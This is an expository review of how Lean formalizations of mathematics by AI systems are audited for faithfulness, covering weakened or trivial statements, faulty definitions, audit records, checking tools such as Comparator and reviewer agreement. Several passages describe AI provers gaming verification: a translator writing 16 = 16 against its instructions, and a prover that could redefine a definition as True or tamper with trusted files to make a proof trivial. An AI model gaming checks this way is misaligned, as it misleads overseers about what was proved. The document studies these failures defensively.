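*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that use Lean to choose between answers to mathematics problems. One language model proposes answers. Another turns the problem and a proposed answer into a Lean theorem, which should be provable only if the answer is right. A proof that Lean accepts counts in favour of the answer.

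A set of 378 short-answer problems yielded 314 proved statements, which a program sorted into categories. One annotator then examined a stratified sample of 45 examples, drawn separately from each category.

| Category | Share of the 314 | Example | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic identity | 40.1% | 2 · 2003 − 1 = 4005 | 6 of 6 faithful |
| Statement with quantifiers, divisors or similar structure | 33.4% | There is an n with n > 125 and n = 129 | 0 of 6 faithful |
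| Trivial identity | 22.9% | 16 = 16 | Not faithful |
| Flagged as false | 2.5% | 3/20 = 0.15 | The flag was a mistake |

Bourigault and colleagues weighted the audit results by the size of each category and estimated that about 43% of the proved statements are faithful. The automatic check had counted 73.6% as correct and non-trivial.

The second example in the table comes from a problem whose answer is 129. The statement is true, since 129 is greater than 125, but it omits the condition that made 129 the answer. It would still be true if the answer were changed to 130 in both the problem and the code. The third example comes from a problem about an equilateral triangle inscribed in a parabola, where the side length is 16√3. The only answer with a Lean proof was 16, which is wrong, and the theorem was 16 = 16. The translating model had instructions not to write such identities and to make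 the theorem false if the answer was wrong.

The 43% is a rough figure because it depends mainly on twelve examples and one person's judgement. In the category where all six examples were faithful, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 54%, and in the category where none of the six were, it could be as high as 46%. The overall share could therefore be from about 24% to 58%. The translator was also a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the figure is a poor guide to how current frontier models perform.

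The estimate also depends on how strict the auditor is. The source question in the first example is "what is the 2003rd odd number?", and the annotator accepted the formal statement because the nth odd number is 2n − 1. But finding that formula is most of the problem, and the translator did it outside Lean. A stricter auditor could reject the statement, which would lower the estimate.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues are stricter about a similar problem, which defines a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. They fault a Lean version that contains only 2⁶ + 6² = 100. That seems too harsh for a statement audit, since substituting the numbers into the definition gives this equation immediately. The complaint is reasonable if the problem is meant to test whether a prover can apply a definition.

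Weak statements make AI provers look better than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that provers solved fewer ProofNet problems after people restored the weakened statements to their intended strength. They also report that the AI system Aristotle resolved a weaker form of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mismatch until the system found a trivial proof, so a surprisingly easy proof is a good reason to reread the conclusion.

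### Conclusions that are too strong

A stronger conclusion is usually acceptable once someone has proved it. For example, the Lean version of Butcher's Theorem 406C gives formulas for the constants C and D. Butcher's original states only that suitable constants exist, so it doesn't imply the Lean version.

An auditor should still check what the formulas depend on. If the source claims that one C works for every step size h, a formula for C that contains h would not establish this. The formulas in the Lean version of 406C use only the method's coefficients and the problem's Lipschitz constants, so they pass this check.

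Changing the constant in a bound strengthens the result only if the bound becomes tighter, meaning a smaller upper bound or a larger lower bound. Meek and colleagues therefore tell their LLM judge to reject a changed bound unless it is strictly tighter.

If the proof is still a `sorry`, a stronger conclusion is risky because it may be false. Suppose a translator turns "every continuous function on [0, 1] is bounded" into "every continuous function on [0, 1] is bounded by 1". No prover can prove the new statement, and a failed attempt gives no information about the original theorem. A counterexample to the Lean version doesn't refute the original either, which matters if the original is an open conjecture.

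False statements are common in test sets, although an overstated conclusion is only one cause. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 ProofNet statements, found that 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful but not false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 problems whose Lean statements were unprovable, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

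A formal statement that is stronger than its source can be wrong for the purpose even if it is true and proved. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged its handling of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithful. In one common failure, the student's step was vague or trivial, and the translation made a stronger claim than the student had meant. A teacher needs to know what the student wrote, even if the stronger claim is true.

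### Matching claims to clauses

An auditor can find missing parts by listing the source's claims one by one and pointing to the Lean clause that carries each. For the original version of the 1983 Olympiad problem, the list is short:

| Source | Lean |
|---|---|
| a, b and c are lengths | `0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c` |
| They are the sides of a triangle | `c < a + b`, `b < a + c`, `a < b + c` |
| The expression is at least 0 | `0 ≤ a^2 * b * (a - b) + …` |
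| Determine when equality occurs | *nothing* |

The gap in the last row is obvious in the table but easy to miss in the code. "If and only if" and "exactly one" each need two rows. In every row, the source and the formal statement should also have the same range of values and the same constants.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* used much the same method. Its annotators linked each part of the source to the code that expresses it and marked the parts that had no counterpart. Some of these, such as informal commentary, were harmless. Checking every part is important even after finding a fault. When GPT-6 Astra did the same task on statements with two defects, it found exactly one of them in 68% of cases.

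The auditor should then read the table from right to left. A clause in the Lean conclusion that matches nothing in the source makes the theorem stronger, so it needs either a finished proof or a separate check that it is true. The auditor should also judge the hypotheses and the conclusion separately, since a long list of correct hypotheses can distract from a poor conclusion. *FaithSieve* (2026), an automatic grader of proofs, scores the two separately and multiplies the scores, so a conclusion score of 0 makes the total 0.

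If a problem has a single answer, another test is to replace that answer with a wrong one and see whether the statement is still provable. This exposes both "n > 125 and n = 129" and 16 = 16. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) automates this test by flagging any statement for which Lean proves two different answers. Two judges both considered 17 of the flagged statements faithful at first, but changed their verdicts on all 17 when told that two answers had passed. The test flagged only 1.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's translations of 626 problems, however, and it doesn't apply to a theorem like the triangle inequality above, which has no answer to replace.

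## Definitions that the statement depends on

Comparing a Lean statement with its source clause by clause works only if each name in the code means what it seems to mean. In case B-081, most of the reviewers misunderstood the name `HasSum`, although it is a standard Mathlib definition. AI systems also write their own definitions, and a mistake in one changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it without changing the theorem's text.

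### An empty definition

Here is a Lean version of "every continuous real-valued function on the interval [0, 1] is bounded":

```lean
def BoundedOnUnit (f : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop := True

theorem bounded_of_continuous (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc 0 1)) :
    BoundedOnUnit f := trivial
```

The first line defines `BoundedOnUnit f` as `True`, which always holds, so the theorem has nothing to do with boundedness, even though it looks right and compiles with a complete proof. Its one-word proof never uses the continuity of f. A correct definition would replace `True` with `∃ M, ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, |f x| ≤ M`. The theorem statement would look the same, but its proof would have to show that f is bounded.

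A translator might write `True` as a placeholder and never replace it. If the placeholder were `sorry`, `#print axioms` would list `sorryAx` for the theorem, but it doesn't flag `True`. At most, Lean warns that the definition doesn't use f.

Searching the code for `True` finds only the most obvious empty definitions. The condition `∃ M, |f 0| ≤ M` is just as empty, since M can be |f(0)|. A better test is to try a function that should fail the definition. The function 1/x is unbounded on [0, 1], so with the correct definition Lean can prove `¬ BoundedOnUnit (fun x => 1 / x)`. With either empty definition, that statement is false. An auditor should also try a function that should satisfy the definition, such as a constant one, in case the definition excludes every function. Browning and colleagues suggested testing special cases in this way when they had AI models audit their statements from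 the Annals.

### A definition of something that doesn't exist

A definition can also give a value to an object that doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and includes the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The Lean version defines n with `sInf`, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, for example, always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. Lean still sets n = 0 and r = 1, and accepts the theorem.

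Bastounis and colleagues use this example to argue that faithful translation has a fundamental limit. If the equation has at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can decide in every case whether the smallest n exists. Even a program that could solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops, could not do this. An AI translator therefore can't always tell whether the textbook's sentence has a meaning to preserve. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument and conclude that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem.

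The limit matters little for an audit because it applies to a method that must give the right answer for every possible equation, and people don't have such a method either. An auditor has one definition to judge and can ask for a Lean proof that the set in it is not empty. If nobody can supply one, the auditor can record that the source may not define anything.

### Following the definitions down

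The auditor lists the definitions a statement uses, then the definitions those use, and continues until the only ones left are already trusted, usually because they come from Mathlib. The auditor still has to confirm that a Mathlib definition is the one the source needs, but not that it is correct in itself.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a Lean proof of a theorem about quantum proof systems, with all the code written by language models. A mathematician who co-wrote the original paper joined the project team to audit the main theorem, tracing its definitions down to Lean's primitives and looking for weakened conclusions and unintended hypotheses. An author is an especially good auditor because an author knows best what the definitions should mean.

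How much an auditor has to read depends mainly on how much of the subject Mathlib already covers. Before choosing their 50 theorems, Browning and colleagues rated the main results of 207 Annals papers by how hard they would be to state in Lean. Only 40 received the easiest rating, meaning Mathlib already had all the definitions. For 30 papers, writing the definitions would be a major research project. Theorems about symplectic geometry, Shimura varieties and several other subjects are often essentially impossible to state in Lean at present.

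Buzzard's November post on Xena has two examples of what happens when an AI system or a contributor fills such gaps:

- **The classification of finite simple groups.** These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with Axiom's statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions.
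- **The Hodge conjecture.** This is a famous problem about which features of certain geometric shapes come from polynomial equations. A proposed Lean statement relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which lacks, among other things, the cycle class map that connects the equations with those features.

At 40 lines to a page, the 5,600 lines of crucial definitions would fill about 140 pages. That is a lot to read for one statement, but little compared with the proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its agents produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days, so the crucial definitions are roughly one line in 7,700. Even so, Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. Browning and colleagues are considering using Tau Ceti to state more theorems from the Annals, but they insist that every definition would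 still need careful review.

Missing definitions may also explain some of the criticism of Meta's translations of 26 textbooks. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Brian Nugent, who found that in the algebraic geometry book the system had proved the parts already in Mathlib, about 60% of the book, and failed on everything else. Another user, Jack McCarthy, examined a different book. Meta had reported translating 56% of its target statements, but McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error.

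### When a proof is evidence for the definitions

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is right. The strength of such evidence depends on where a faulty definition appears and whether it is too broad (at the extreme, `True`) or too narrow (at the extreme, `False`).

| The theorem uses the definition in | Definition too broad | Definition too narrow |
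|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis | The theorem covers extra cases, so it may be false. A proof shows that it isn't. | The theorem covers too few cases. A proof doesn't reveal this. |
| The conclusion | The theorem establishes too little. A proof doesn't reveal this. | The theorem claims too much, so it may be false. A proof shows that it isn't. |

If the definition has a "not" in front of it, the columns swap. In two of the four cases, a mistake in the definition can make the theorem easier to prove, so a finished proof is no evidence that the definition is correct.

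The classification of finite simple groups says that every such group is isomorphic to (has the same structure as) a group on a list. The list has 26 sporadic groups and eighteen infinite families: the cyclic groups whose size is a prime number, the alternating groups on five or more symbols, and sixteen families of groups "of Lie type". The definitions of the sporadic groups are therefore part of the theorem's conclusion. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. If a mistake in its Lean definition produced some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would accept no proof of it.

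For the sporadic groups, Buzzard's argument is stronger than it first appears. If each of the 26 definitions describes a single group and the definitions of the infinite families are right, then by the proved theorem each of the 26 real sporadic groups matches one of the 26 definitions. Two different groups can't match the same definition, so every definition must describe a real sporadic group. The only possible mistake left is in the names, such as swapping those of the Monster and another group.

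A proof gives much less protection against a list that is too long. If the list wrongly included the alternating group on four symbols, which is not simple, it would still contain every finite simple group. A family defined too loosely could even include all the finite simple groups, which would make the theorem trivial. An auditor with limited time should therefore read the definitions of the families before those of the sporadic groups. A Lean proof that every group on the list is simple would rule out groups that don't belong there, but it would not rule out a family whose definition merely repeats "finite simple group".

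The Hodge file contains only a statement, so no proof supports its definitions. Cohomology groups record the features in question. If the definitions made all of these groups zero, the conjecture would be trivially true, and a system that found a short proof would have exposed a faulty definition rather than solved the conjecture.

In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built a statement that is too easy to prove. It resembles Goldbach's conjecture that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, p and q. Instead of requiring p + q = n, it requires in effect that p + q − n = 0 in the natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0. The primes p = q = 3 therefore work for every even n from 6 upwards. The online version of comparator reported that the proof had passed all six of its kernel checks.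 Karazoupis also tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6.

### The Yang–Mills theorem

OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory included a proved statement that was too weak. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI's result is that the theory exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five experts examined the Lean proof. David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) chairs the committee, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*.

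In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in the committee's update of 3 November that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also checking whether the formalization agreed with the informal treatment.

On 25 November Douglas and colleagues announced that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

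Any theorem of the form "there is an object with these properties" might be proved with the wrong object, because that object may have the properties too. For example, a theory of particles that never interact can satisfy the usual axioms for a quantum field theory, so a proof that some theory satisfies those axioms would not show that Yang–Mills theory exists. The statement also has to identify the theory as Yang–Mills, and deciding whether it does takes someone who knows the physics.

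The outcome also shows that a construction can be stronger than the theorem stated about it. OpenAI's construction had the properties the committee wanted, but the original theorem didn't fully state them. The committee released the rest of OpenAI's material the same day, marked as unassessed.

### The October release

The 722 papers that OpenAI published in October 2026 have had much less scrutiny. Of the 290 with Lean code, about 38 have code that omits the main theorem, and an auditor can find this mismatch without reading any definitions. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published the collection before some of the formalizations were complete.

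The headline theorem in the Lean file for the paper on Lech's conjecture is only a corollary. The file is in a folder of challenges for comparator, but passing comparator's check would establish only the corollary, because that is what the trusted statement contains. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates shapes to an algebraic structure, also omits the paper's main theorem.

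It doesn't follow that the other 250 or so Lean statements are faithful. Buzzard writes that people have not yet done the necessary checks for many of the papers, though he has no reason to expect them to fail. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that people considered the problems solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had any chance to examine the results. He points out that the Lean code justifies this view only if its statement matches the article's.

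### Navier–Stokes: one theorem, two proofs

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the release consisted of a 166-page paper and a Lean repository, and the search for the proof took 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of Lean work.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and found two places where they differ:

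- **Lemma 8.6** is about the solution u of an equation Nu = F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of u using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The Lean bound is therefore weaker.
- **The pressure estimate (10.19)** is a step towards showing that two solutions are equal. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof takes a different route.

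Both differences are inside the proof and do not concern the main theorem, which Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows to be correct. They argue that readers still have to review the written proof, because Lean has checked a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

The first difference looks harmless. The paper's short argument for m + 4 derivatives appears sound, and the Lean theorem assumes that F has derivatives of every order, so requiring one more derivative excludes nothing. Lean has also checked that the rest of the formal proof works with the weaker bound. But if an audit targeted Lemma 8.6 itself, as it might a lemma in a textbook, the auditor would have to reject the Lean version because it doesn't imply the printed one.

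The physicist and blogger Francisco Villatoro responded within a week in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean* (2026). He finds the differences unsurprising and argues that people should validate the Lean code, not the accompanying paper. He wants mathematicians to check all of the roughly 423,500 lines of code for conceptual errors, but people only need to check the main statement and its definitions, because Lean has already checked the proof.

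A formal proof may also depart from the written one for a good reason. Axiom's team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof of the classification. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A faithful translation of that argument would have failed at that step, so their proof takes another route.

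## How an audit is carried out and recorded

Others can rely on an auditor's verdict only if they can find out exactly what the auditor compared. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Mark Adams argued for systematic audits, using the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture as his main example. He pointed out that formalizations can contain mistakes and that the field had no accepted process for finding them. AI systems have since made the problem much larger. The audit behind M2F, which supplied the four checks, shows what such a process looks like and how much a record can leave out.

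### The M2F audit

M2F translated large parts of two textbooks and one piece of research exposition. Wang and colleagues give these totals:

| Source | Pages | Lean declarations | Theorems and lemmas to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebl, *Real Analysis* | 312 | 1,195 | 339 |
| Rockafellar, *Convex Analysis* | 140 | 2,620 | 499 |
| Research exposition | 27 | 301 | 37 |
| Total | 479 | 4,116 | 875 |

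The audit took place between the system's two stages, after the statements compiled and before M2F wrote the proofs. For each of the 875 targets, an expert read the Lean statement next to the source passage and applied the four checks. Any statement that failed would have been excluded from the later test of M2F's proof writing. None failed, and none needed an edit. Wang and colleagues then froze the statements, and M2F proved all 875.

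The targets make up about a fifth of the declarations. Many of the others are helper lemmas, which don't need an audit, but some are definitions, which do. The written protocol covers only theorems and lemmas. An expert may well have looked up the definitions to understand a theorem, but the protocol doesn't require it.

A perfect result on 875 statements is surprising. If 1% of M2F's statements were unfaithful and the experts caught every mistake, the chance of finding none would be 0.99⁸⁷⁵, or about 1 in 6,600. So either M2F's error rate was well below 1%, or the experts missed some mistakes.

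### From the Lean code back to the book

Each audited statement has an identifier with three parts:

- `data_file` is the name of the file that holds the text extracted from the book.
- `index` is the number of the item within that file.
- `label` is the item's name in the book, such as "Lemma 1.1".

The first two parts identify one record, which contains the LaTeX text of the theorem, the titles and numbers of its chapter and section, and the labels of any results it depends on. M2F's language model worked from this LaTeX text, and the experts compared the Lean statement with it. The logs keep an exact copy. The label also appears in the comment above the Lean theorem, so a reader can start from either the book or the code. Such links from code back to its source are called provenance links.

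A drawback of using the model's own input as the excerpt is that the record includes the section title but not the paragraphs before the theorem. If the book states a hypothesis in those paragraphs, the model doesn't receive it, and the expert won't see it without opening the book.

M2F's instructions call for a short description in the comment above each Lean theorem and discourage long verbatim passages. Someone who has only the Lean files can therefore read M2F's description of a theorem but not the textbook's original wording.

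### What the audit didn't record

Wang and colleagues say they don't report a separate count of audited statements because they kept no audit ledger (a record with one entry per statement) during their early runs. The number of proof targets is 875, and readers have to take the researchers' word that an expert checked each one.

They also don't report how many experts took part, whether any two of them read the same statement, or how often they disagreed. Without this information, outside readers can't tell whether the perfect result reflects excellent translations or lenient checking.

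M2F doesn't report reading times either. Browning and colleagues report that they wrote their 50 statements over ten months, but they don't say how long the reviews took. The ten minutes per statement assumed earlier for the M2F books is therefore still a guess.

### A later review of M2F

Meek and colleagues later tested M2F's published code with the same two questions they had used on their own translation of Butcher. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded 1,359 of the 1,864 items as Faithful, 42 as Stronger and 463, or 25%, as Different.

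This review and the audit seem to disagree because they compared different things. M2F's published project contains the Lean files but not the textbook excerpts, so Meek and colleagues paired each declaration with the comment above it. For 1,834 of the 1,864 items, the judge compared M2F's code with M2F's own description of it. The other 30, from the beginning of Rockafellar's book, had real source text. Meek and colleagues acknowledge this and call the exercise largely a check of self-consistency.

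A mismatch between code and comment can mean that the comment is wrong. M2F's comment on the mean value theorem mentions the interval [a, b] but doesn't state the Lean theorem's hypothesis that a < b. A strict judge might call this an added assumption, although the textbook implies it. Conversely, if the code and the comment both omit a hypothesis, they match, and the judge has no reason to object.

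The two reviews also covered different sets of statements. At least 989 of the 1,864 items were not among the 875 audited targets, and these could include all 463 that the judge graded as Different. The versions of the code probably differed as well. Meek and colleagues counted 4,636 proofs, 12 `sorry`s and 4 axioms in the M2F project, whereas Wang and colleagues report 4,116 declarations in total, with no `sorry`s or axioms left.

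Nobody has measured how often the judge is wrong about M2F. Two of the researchers checked 20 of the judge's verdicts by hand, but all 20 were about the translation of Butcher.

The results are a good reason not to rely on M2F's comments as a guide to its theorems. They don't show that the experts missed even one mistake, let alone 463. They don't confirm the audit either, because the judge hardly ever saw the textbooks. Two experts could learn much more by comparing a random 100 of the 875 targets with the stored excerpts. If they found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 3%.

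### Records that others can check

Zhang and colleagues published far more about their audits. Each translation has a blinded case number, such as A-030. For the case studies, they print the source statement, the Lean code, the grades from two LLM judges, each reviewer's score, and a note on what went wrong or why people disagreed. They also released the human scores and the translations for the whole study, and they name the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib.

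They also describe the reviewers. Two of the four are authors of the study, and another collected the source statements. Two reported using language models a little. A reader worried about any of this can exclude a reviewer's scores and recalculate the results.

The records have already helped in at least three ways:

- In three items of one audit, the Lean code that the reviewer saw belonged to a different statement. Zhang and colleagues excluded these items before calculating any results.
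- In case B-041, the reviewers gave scores of 0, 0 and 10, which looks like a dispute about mathematics. The note explains that the code doesn't compile. Two reviewers followed the rule that such code scores close to zero, while the third graded the mathematical idea.
- In case B-081, the one with `HasSum`, Zhang and colleagues kept the original scores after the later Lean check, added the correction, and reported what their results would be with the corrected verdict.

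Keeping the original verdict alongside any correction is good practice, because otherwise later readers can't tell how often a project's reviewers make mistakes.

*Formal Conjectures* records corrections instead of individual verdicts. Contributors propose each change in a pull request, which shows the old code next to the new and lets others discuss the edit. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. The pull requests stay public, so anyone can look up how and why a statement changed.

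The project sorts 291 corrected statements by cause:

| Cause | Example | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's syntax | A parenthesis in the wrong place | 9 |
| Lean's types and operations | Subtraction that stops at 0 | 103 |
| Misrepresentation of the source | A wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis | 140 |
| Unstated convention | "For sufficiently large N" | 23 |
| Slip in repeating a problem | "=" where an earlier paper has "≤" | 15 |
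| Mathematical error in the source | Erdős Problem 728 | 1 |

The first three rows are translation errors, and they account for 252 of the 291.

Browning and colleagues give different totals from *Formal Conjectures* for the same project. They count 3,604 formal statements and 511 merged corrections as of 2 October 2026. The 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures* include 2,752 that test or support definitions, which partly explains its higher count. Neither source explains why the numbers of corrections differ.

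One statement can need several corrections, so the 511 corrections do not mean that 14% of the 3,604 statements were wrong. Erdős Problem 274, for example, had a second fault besides the misplaced group G. The problem asks for pieces that together contain every element of the group, but the Lean version only required them to generate it. Two pull requests document the repairs. The count also leaves out mistakes that nobody has found.

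### Freezing a statement after review

A verdict applies only to the statement that the expert read. If an AI system later adds a hypothesis or weakens the conclusion to make the proof easier, the verdict no longer applies.

M2F's second stage is supposed to edit only proofs and helper lemmas. It accepts an edit if the number of errors falls, or if that number stays the same and the number of `sorry`s falls. This rule doesn't compare the statements before and after the edit. The system may also edit the imports and namespaces at the top of the file, which can make a name in the theorem refer to something else. During the first stage, M2F can use `sorry` as a temporary definition. If an expert approved a theorem before M2F had filled in such a definition, the theorem's meaning could still change even if its text stayed the same. There is no evidence that any of this happened, but a final comparison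 with the approved version would rule it out.

Comparator, the strictest of the tests in Lean's manual, makes this comparison. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI systems on open problems, uses it on every submitted proof. *AutoformBench* (2026), a collection of textbook theorems, describes the files involved. The process is as follows:

1. Someone puts the approved statement in a trusted file called `Challenge.lean`, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The definitions it needs go in `ChallengeDeps.lean`.
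2. The AI system receives a copy and writes its proof in `Submission.lean`. It may add lemmas and definitions of its own.
3. Comparator checks the submission against the trusted files. The theorem's statement has to be identical, and so does every definition it depends on. The proof may use only permitted axioms.

The check on definitions is essential because, without it, an AI system could make a proof trivial by changing a definition such as `BoundedOnUnit` to `True` in its own copy while leaving the text of the theorem unchanged.

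The AI system can also tamper with its own copy of the trusted files or of Mathlib. This has no effect in *FrontierMath Erdős*, because only the submitted source code leaves the system's workspace, and Comparator checks that code against clean copies.

Other tools do similar work:

- **SafeVerify** also compares a submission with a trusted statement. *h1* (2026), which describes an AI prover, uses it partly because it also accepts a proof that the statement is false.
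- **AXLE**'s `verify_proof` is faster but less strict. *AXLE* (2026) explains that it deliberately leaves out defences against some rare kinds of cheating.

A second tool can expose a problem that the first missed. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of conjectures about integer sequences, checked proofs with SafeVerify and then with Comparator. Comparator confirmed all the accepted proofs except those for five conjectures, whose Lean statements turned out to have an unusual defect.

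None of these tools can check whether the trusted statement is faithful. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) recommends challenge files because they give everyone the same target, but warns that the target may be wrong.

Freezing a statement works best before anyone has a proof, because nobody can then adjust the statement to suit the proof. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations uses a statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures*, with changes only to details such as imports and notation. The same collection supplied the statements for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps.

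*Formal Conjectures* publishes fixed snapshots of its collection so that researchers can compare AI systems on the same problems. A later audit of one set of 100 statements found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the intended problems but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. The project puts corrections into the next version and leaves old snapshots unchanged, so earlier scores still refer to the same problems and readers can see which ones were faulty.

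Each snapshot also fixes the version of Mathlib, because an update can change what a statement means without changing its text.

### A model ledger entry

The mean value theorem is a convenient example of what a ledger could contain. Roughly, it says that on any smooth enough stretch of a graph, the slope at some point equals the average slope. M2F's statement, from its translation of Lebl's book, is:

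```lean
theorem mean_value_theorem {f : ℝ → ℝ} {a b : ℝ} (h₁ : a < b)
    (hcont : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc a b))
    (hdiff : DifferentiableOn ℝ f (Set.Ioo a b)) :
    ∃ c ∈ Set.Ioo a b, f b - f a = deriv f c * (b - a) := by sorry
```

`Set.Icc a b` is the interval from a to b with its endpoints, `Set.Ioo a b` is the same interval without them, and `deriv f c` is the derivative of f at c.

In the entry below, the theorem, its label and the version of Lean are real. The other details are invented.

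| Field | Entry | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `derivatives.json`, 12, Theorem 4.2.4 | Which theorem in the book this is |
| Source | Edition and page, the full text of the theorem, and the paragraph before it | Whether the excerpt is accurate and complete |
| Lean statement | The code above, with its file name and project version | Whether anyone has changed it since |
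| Software | Lean 4.26.0-rc2 and the exact Mathlib version | What the library's names meant at the time |
| Definitions read | `ContinuousOn`, `DifferentiableOn`, `deriv`, `Set.Icc`, `Set.Ioo`, all from Mathlib | Whether the auditor skipped one |
| Quantifiers | For all f, a and b, there is a c. It may depend on all three, as in the book. | Whether the order matches |
| Side conditions | The book implies a < b by its interval notation. `deriv f c` would be 0 if f had no derivative at c, but `hdiff` rules this out. | Whether a junk value could matter |
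| Conclusion | The same equation, with c strictly between a and b | Whether any part is missing |
| Added assumptions | None. In Lean, f is defined on all real numbers, but any function on [a, b] extends to one. | Whether the theorem covers fewer cases |
| Verdict | Faithful | How this statement counts in the totals |
| First auditor | Name or code, date, 8 minutes | Who is responsible, and what the audit cost |
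| Second auditor | Faithful, without seeing the first verdict, 6 minutes | How often auditors disagree |
| Frozen copy | Location of the challenge file, and its checksum | Whether the proved theorem is the audited one |
| Corrections | None so far | Whether someone has found a mistake since |

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the checksum will almost certainly change too.

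M2F's logs already contain several of these fields, including the identifier, the excerpt and the version of Lean. Most of the missing fields concern the human audit: who read the statement, when, what they concluded and why. Recording these adds at most a few minutes per statement. The reasons are the most useful part, because if the entry contained only the word "Faithful", a reader who wondered about `deriv f c` would have to repeat the audit to find out whether the auditor had considered it.

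## How often expert reviewers disagree or miss errors

A second reviewer will not always agree with the first. Zhang and colleagues published every reviewer's scores, so they give the most detailed figures on how often reviewers disagree.

Their four reviewers, two of them authors of the study, all had graduate training in mathematics or computer science, and none received payment.

On a scale from 0 to 10, a score of 9 allows a tiny mismatch and still counts as faithful, while a 7 or 8 means a noticeable mismatch. When several people read the same translation, the majority decides. Code that doesn't compile counts as unfaithful.

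| What the reviewers read | Reviewers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of an AI agent's translations that the LLM judge GPT-5.2 had accepted | 1 | 69 of 72 |
| All the agent's compiling translations that at least one of two LLM judges had rejected | 3 | 13 of 67, by majority |
| Translations of randomly chosen statements by another AI system, Aristotle | 3 | 47 of 59, by majority |

With only one reader, the 72 translations in the first row can't reveal any disagreement. The other two samples can:

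| | Agent's rejected translations accepted | Aristotle's translations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 | 22 of 67 (33%) | 36 of 58 (62%) |
| Reviewer 3 | 18 of 67 (27%) | 51 of 59 (86%) |
| Reviewer 4 | 8 of 62 (13%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |

If a single reviewer had audited the rejected translations, the number accepted could have been 8 or 22, depending on the reviewer. We cannot correct for this by treating some reviewers as strict and others as lenient, because Reviewer 2 was the most lenient on the agent's translations and the strictest on Aristotle's.

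Zhang and colleagues also compared the reviewers on 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, nearly all of them from the agent. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 69.6% to 74.6% of these. The published figures imply that all three reviewers agreed on 36 of the 63 translations they had all scored. Pairs agreed more often, 76% to 91% of the time, on Aristotle's translations, which were a random sample rather than a set of suspicious cases.

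Part of the disagreement comes from the pass mark. An 8 fails and a 9 passes, so two reviewers with nearly the same opinion can reach opposite verdicts. At least two translations failed because two of the three reviewers gave them an 8.

### What kappa measures

Two reviewers can agree often without reading anything. If each of them rejects 80% of the statements at random, both reject 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

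κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

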